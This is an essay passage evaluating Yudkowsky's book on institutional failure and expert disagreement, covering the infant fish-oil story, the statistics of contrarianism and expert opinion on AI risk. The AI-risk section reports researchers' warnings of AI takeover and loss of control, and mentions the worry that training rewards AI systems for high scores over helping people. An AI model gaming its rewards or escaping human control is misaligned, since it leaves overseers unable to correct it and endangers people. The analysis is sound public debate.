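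### Infant intravenous nutrition

Some babies cannot digest food, often because they are missing part of the bowel, and must get all their nutrients, including fat, through a vein. For decades, US hospitals used a soybean oil emulsion as the fat. Many babies who depended on it for months developed cholestasis, in which bile builds up and damages the liver. *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates* (Guthrie and Burrin, 2021) cites a study of 6,543 infants in which 14% of those fed through a vein for two to four weeks had cholestasis, compared with 85% of those fed this way for more than 100 days.

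Alexander wrote that about a third of babies who got the standard formula died, and that with the right fats "the 33% death rate disappears". The figures in Yudkowsky's book are less dramatic. He quotes a popular diet book by Paul and Shou-Ching Jaminet, which gives a death rate of 30% by age four for babies with short bowels. The diet book also compares two groups of babies who already had liver damage. Of the 42 on fish oil, 3 (7%) died and one needed a liver transplant, while of the 49 on soybean oil, 12 (24%) died and six needed transplants. That is a large difference if the oil caused it.

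The oil may not have caused all of the improvement. *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease* (Abi-Aad, Lovell and colleagues, 2025) describes what seems to be the same comparison. Cholestasis reversed six times as fast in the 44 patients on fish oil as in the 49 on soybean oil, but the soybean oil group were historical controls, meaning they had been treated earlier. If hospitals had since become better at preventing feeding-line infections, for example, which also damage the liver, the later patients would have done better on any oil.

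The other reason is that the doses differed. The soybean group received 3 grams of fat per kilogram of body weight a day and the fish-oil group at most 1 gram, and cutting the amount of soybean oil may itself protect the liver. In an early study that Guthrie and Burrin cite, 10 of 18 patients on 3 grams of soybean oil developed cholestasis, compared with 1 of 17 on 1 gram.

Guthrie and Burrin also describe a double-blind trial in infants who already had the disease, in which both groups received 1.5 grams of oil. While the infants were on intravenous feeding, fish oil stopped the disease from getting worse but didn't reverse it. Once they moved to ordinary feeding, those who had received fish oil recovered faster. In another trial, infants received 1 gram of one oil or the other from the start, and none developed cholestasis. Fish oil therefore probably helps infants who are already ill,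 but there is no good evidence that it prevents the disease.

Alexander was close to right when he wrote in November 2017 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only the soybean formula for infants. The FDA had approved SMOFlipid, a blend containing 15% fish oil, for adults in 2016, and doctors could give it to infants off-label. Omegaven, the pure fish-oil emulsion, still required special permission. The FDA approved it in July 2018 as a source of calories and fatty acids for children with cholestasis. FDA staff wrote in *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (AAP News, 2018) that the supporting studies weren't designed well enough to show that Omegaven was better than soybean oil, or even as good.

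Alexander returned to the story in 2021 in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. It began at Boston Children's Hospital in 2002, when the pharmacist Kathleen Gura needed a soy-free emulsion for a child with an allergy. The FDA let her import Omegaven within 48 hours. She gave what was left over to a colleague, Mark Puder, who found that it prevented liver disease in mice. In 2004 they gave it to a dying newborn, who recovered. They wrote almost 20 grant proposals and kept hearing that everyone knew the fats weren't the problem. The manufacturer saw little profit in an expensive application for a cheap product that treated a rare disease, and didn't apply for approval until 2012.

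The Boston team also refused to run a larger controlled trial because they believed babies in the control group would die, but doctors elsewhere wanted stronger evidence before changing their practice. The dispute was public by the time J.A. (2013) petitioned the White House in *Fast Track Approval Of The Drug Omagaven*, complaining that the FDA was demanding a controlled study that Puder would not conduct.

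In this account the FDA looks fairly good, and it even paid for a small trial. The blogger Kevin Drum, at Jabberwocking, criticised Alexander for using the story against the agency. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* that the FDA's staff had done their jobs well, but that the approval system had still kept a useful treatment from babies. He cut his estimate of the delay from twenty years to between five and ten. The details fit Yudkowsky's theory of institutions better than they fit a story about a foolish regulator, since the manufacturer and the funders had little to gain by acting sooner.

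Yudkowsky's biological explanation has held up less well. He emphasised that soybean oil is low in DHA, an omega-3 fat the body uses as a structural material, and high in omega-6 fats, which interfere with the body's production of DHA. Researchers now also suspect plant sterols, cholesterol-like substances that are common in soybean oil and nearly absent from fish oil. Abi-Aad and colleagues report that mice on fish oil stayed healthy but developed cholestasis when researchers added one of these sterols. A blend high in DHA could therefore still harm the liver if it also contained a lot of plant sterols.

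The standard treatment was probably harming babies, and the alternative was probably better for babies with liver disease, though by less than Alexander's review suggested. The Boston team made the discovery. Yudkowsky cites the Jaminets' diet book for it, and Alexander also first read about it there, in 2014, although he thought the book was generally bad.

### Three chosen successes

Yudkowsky describes the Japanese example and the lights as cherry-picked, and he also mentions some failures. He endorsed the writer Gary Taubes's theories about obesity, which he now thinks were badly wrong, and he lost money to John betting that AI would improve more slowly than it did.

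Three successes are weak evidence of a person's accuracy unless you know how many views they were selected from. Suppose someone holds 30 unpopular views, each with an independent 10% chance of being right. He has about a 59% chance of being right at least three times, which would give him enough examples for a book like this one. If he had named three of those views in advance, the chance of all three being right would be one in a thousand.

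The three examples can still support the more limited claim that respected institutions sometimes persist in errors that an attentive outsider can recognise. One good case is enough for that, and infant formula is probably the best. But on both infant formula and Japan, Yudkowsky was following specialists who disagreed with the institution, while the remedy he devised himself did about as well as the standard one in its only trial. This record is better evidence that he can choose between experts, which a modest person also has to do, than that he can do without them.

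## When institutional failure justifies dissent, and the case of AI risk

Yudkowsky says that successful contrarians mostly choose between experts. In the book's fourth chapter he compares this to picking which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it yourself. He thinks a reader can do this many times in a lifetime, in disputes where she can follow the arguments reasonably well. About once a year, after a few weeks of research and testing, she might also combine existing contrarian ideas into something that works better for her than the standard option. Improving on what civilisation knows takes years of work, and he thinks most people get between zero and two chances to do it. A few people might get as many as ten, and he considers anyone who claims more a crackpot.

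Yudkowsky's own attempts at a yearly improvement include the lights for his wife and a meal-replacement drink he designed to control his weight, but the drink failed. He names his work on decision theory (the study of how an ideal agent should choose) as an original contribution, and adds that others soon improved on it. Lewis objected in 2017 that the academic decision theorists who had seen this work were lukewarm about it at best.

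### Hanson and Mowshowitz

In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson agreed that people can often improve on official advice when making their own choices. A driver with a GPS can ignore a highway sign that officials placed to keep traffic away from complaining residents. An investor can buy an index fund even though official advisers recommend more active investing. In such cases the advisers are partly serving someone else, and the individual can act without them.

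But everyone could agree on all of this, so it doesn't explain why people disagree, or why a reader should expect to pick the right side when experts disagree. Hanson says that to expect this, the reader would have to be more meta-rational than the disputing experts, not just more so than the general public. He called the book "really two disconnected books" and recommended the one about institutions.

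He did suggest a possible connection. High-status experts may deny that bad incentives distort their advice, and other people may be reluctant to contradict them. Someone willing to be cynical about institutions would then be right more often than someone who isn't. Hanson thought this was only a partial explanation, because Yudkowsky's advice also seems to allow siding with high-status experts against low-status ones.

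The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Hanson was asking Yudkowsky for a kind of proof that nobody asks of experts. He argued that you can disagree with experts without being better than them, as long as you have some observation or analysis they haven't fully taken into account. For example, a patient who knows that a cream didn't work has evidence the dermatologist lacked when he prescribed it, even if the dermatologist knows far more about skin.

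Suppose the experts give a claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and you have seen evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they haven't counted this evidence, the odds become 3 to 4 and you should move to about 43%, though the experts are probably still right to doubt the claim. If they have counted it, you should stay at 20%. So Mowshowitz is right that you can learn something the experts don't know without being their equal. But you still have to judge whether they have counted your evidence, and Lewis thinks most mavericks get this wrong. The experts often know about the evidence already and don't discuss it because it is weak.

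### How often the alarm is false

Lewis thinks disagreeing with experts is worthwhile only if expert bodies go wrong in a fair number of cases where a reasonable outsider could do better, and outsiders can reliably tell which cases those are. The book explains how institutions go wrong better than it explains how to tell when they have, though Yudkowsky gives an example of the false incentive stories he warns against.

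Some parents drove for hours every month to buy fish oil from Boston Children's Hospital. Few would make such extraordinary efforts if babies died on the faulty formula because their parents didn't really care about them. That explanation is mistaken, even though it fits the pattern of decision-makers who gain nothing. Yudkowsky has made a similar mistake. After reading attacks on string theory, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, although they had already searched 90% of the range where it might be. They found it in the remaining 10%, and he stopped making bets of that kind.

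False alarms can make an outsider's test for inadequacy unreliable, even if it catches most expert errors. Suppose that 10% of expert positions are wrong, and that the test flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 positions, it would flag 80 wrong ones and 180 sound ones, so only 31% of the flagged positions (80/260) would be wrong. If the test flagged only 5% of the sound positions, or 45, and still caught the same 80 errors, 64% of the flagged positions (80/125) would be wrong.

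The answer also depends on how many expert positions are wrong to begin with. The table shows how often a flagged position is wrong if the test still catches 80% of errors.

| Expert positions that are wrong | With 20% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% |

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the future of AI, thought Yudkowsky had achieved some striking successes but tended to overestimate how often institutions are dysfunctional. In the table, if only 10% of expert positions are wrong but someone believes 30% are, he will trust a flag from the weaker test about twice as much as he should.

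Shulman's remedy is to look harder for good reasons behind what the experts do. He thinks Yudkowsky did this for quantum mechanics, where he favours the "many-worlds" interpretation. The physicists on each side publish their arguments and say they aren't relying on obscure ones, so an outsider can compare them. Shulman had not seen Yudkowsky take anything like the same care over nutrition, where he mistakenly endorsed Taubes.

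An idea that is probably wrong can still be worth investigating. If an idea has a 10% chance of being right and would be worth $1 million if it were, a $10,000 study that would settle the matter has an expected payoff of $100,000. Lewis would encourage the study but have the investigator admit that the experts are probably right. He compares good contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. Hanson similarly thinks someone attempting a big advance may do better by assuming that she is unusually meta-rational, but only on the topics where she might make that advance. Lewis concedes that many people may find it hard to spend their lives on an idea they expect to fail, so some good research may depend on overconfidence.

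### Yudkowsky's institute and his novel

Alexander's review doesn't discuss AI risk. Yudkowsky brings it up in the book when he discusses his own institute, and his critics do so when they discuss his record.

Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival asked Yudkowsky why MIRI thought it could do better than academia. He answered that MIRI relies on individual donations, so its staff can take on long projects without competing to publish in the best journals. He says they took his answer as a claim to higher status.

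An individual can beat the official advice by acting alone, but Hanson doubted that this advantage helps MIRI much, because MIRI has to work through other people. He guessed that Yudkowsky thinks he and his associates care more about truth than others do, and noted that many sides in many disputes say the same of themselves. Yudkowsky's answer identifies a real problem with academia. But donors can distort research too, perhaps by rewarding dramatic conclusions, and an institute that stays out of the journals hears less from expert critics.

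Yudkowsky defends ambitious projects more generally in *Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue he published as a supplement to the book. It is set in 2010, when he is starting a Harry Potter novel meant to teach readers to think rationally. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky from 2014, tells him that the novel will become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on a fan-fiction site and will lead a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to attend MIRI's workshops. The younger Yudkowsky puts the chance of doing at least that well at about 10%, while a character called Pat Modesto thinks 0.1% would be generous.

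The novel did do that well. If two people had recorded those forecasts in 2010, the result would have favoured the 10% forecast by a factor of 100. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew the result, and he chose the novel as his example because it had succeeded. He makes a better point about how Pat argues. Pat says being wrong feels just like being right. Yudkowsky answers that people can say this just as easily to someone who is right, so it doesn't help tell the two apart.

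### What experts now think about AI risk

AI risk is the best example in Yudkowsky's favour. Even Lewis, who thought Yudkowsky's community had a poor record, wrote in 2017 that it had "one big win" on AI. Lewis also proposed that people who think they have evidence that experts lack should test this by publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their minds.

In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Among the 1,321 asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the newest survey, which Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic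 risk*, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. An earlier survey, which Tech Brew (2025) reported, found that four in ten thought AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% thought it should. The questions differ, so these figures don't show how far opinion has moved.

Extinction isn't what most researchers worry about most, though. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 of them an open question about their greatest worry, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction didn't dominate the answers. Someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that seem more likely or more immediate.

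Some prominent researchers give stronger warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" of September 2026. He judged current models low-risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10%, in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

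In September, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

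These people know the technology well, but they aren't a random sample of experts. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the researchers' mean. The question was slightly different and was asked more than two years later, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The same may be true of people who choose to work on AI safety.

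### Which of Yudkowsky's claims they support

Experts agree most with the claim that AI could be catastrophic. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI progress could outpace people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress.

But a modest person could have taken this risk seriously without overruling the experts. One of Lewis's readers pointed out in 2017 that AI researchers and effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) gave similar probabilities but disagreed more about whether small probabilities deserved attention. Even a 0.5% chance of extinction, a tenth of the 2023 median for extinction or disempowerment, would mean 40 million expected deaths among eight billion people.

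Many experts have also come to think that very capable AI is near, and some of their forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

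*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that the institute began in April 2026. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The superforecasters, people with excellent general forecasting records, said 2028. A modest person would have to decide which group to defer to.

People who expected fast progress also made mistakes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its detailed scenario, AI 2027, and found that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Yudkowsky's own record is mixed, since he lost his bet with John when AI improved faster than he expected.

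Expert opinion has moved much less towards the claim that catastrophe is almost certain. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI come close to this claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are lower bounds, so they don't rule out near-certainty, but someone who thought extinction 95% likely would be unlikely to describe the risk as "at least 10%". Christiano's "high risk" is closer to Yudkowsky's view, though well short of certainty.

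The technical forecasts are harder to score. In a debate published in 2021, Yudkowsky drew on human evolution to argue that general intelligence could arrive suddenly. Christiano expected a smoother path, with powerful but less general systems arriving first. They struggled to find bets because they were often making predictions about different things. The long series of useful systems since then fits Christiano's view better, but AI could still improve suddenly once it automates AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says it is hard to predict how much that would speed up progress.

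Christiano's alarm doesn't show that Yudkowsky was right about this. The worry at the Hinton Lectures was that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, which could be dangerous even if progress is smooth. Experts may also have changed their minds because of what AI systems can now do rather than because of Yudkowsky's arguments. If so, he deserves credit for raising the alarm early, but less for his explanation of how the disaster would happen.

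### Are effective altruists too contrarian?

The philosopher David Thorstad accuses effective altruists of making extraordinary claims about AI on thin evidence. How much evidence they need depends on the claim. Someone who starts from the researchers' median of 5% has odds of 1 to 19. To reach 10%, she needs evidence only about twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while to reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, she needs evidence 361 times as likely. Thorstad's criticism is much stronger against the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain than against the view that the risk deserves serious work.

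Yarrow Bouchard argued in 2025 that effective altruists are too ready to reject established views. Lewis had made a similar complaint in 2017, and added that they deferred too much to a few of their own leaders. If he was right about that, agreement within the community is weak evidence. One reader replied that he saw no single view that the community had converged on, and that it was known for arguing.

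Some evidence suggests that the underlying habit isn't peculiar to effective altruists. A review of experiments on how people use information from others found 45 studies in which people gave it too little weight and only four in which they gave it too much. These experiments give Yudkowsky's readers a reason to doubt his view that they are more likely to be underconfident.

A community that always deferred to experts might have started work on AI risk later, which is the obvious reply to Bouchard. But AI risk is one success among many unpopular views, and effective altruists didn't need to be confident about it to act on it. In 2017 a reader told Lewis that the sceptical AI researchers' arguments were so weak that he should stop treating them as peers. Lewis replied that the reader should move towards their view anyway, because people who dismiss experts for disagreeing with them usually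 do worse. Expert opinion has since moved towards the reader's view. But someone who followed Lewis's advice could have given the danger a lower probability and still funded the same research.
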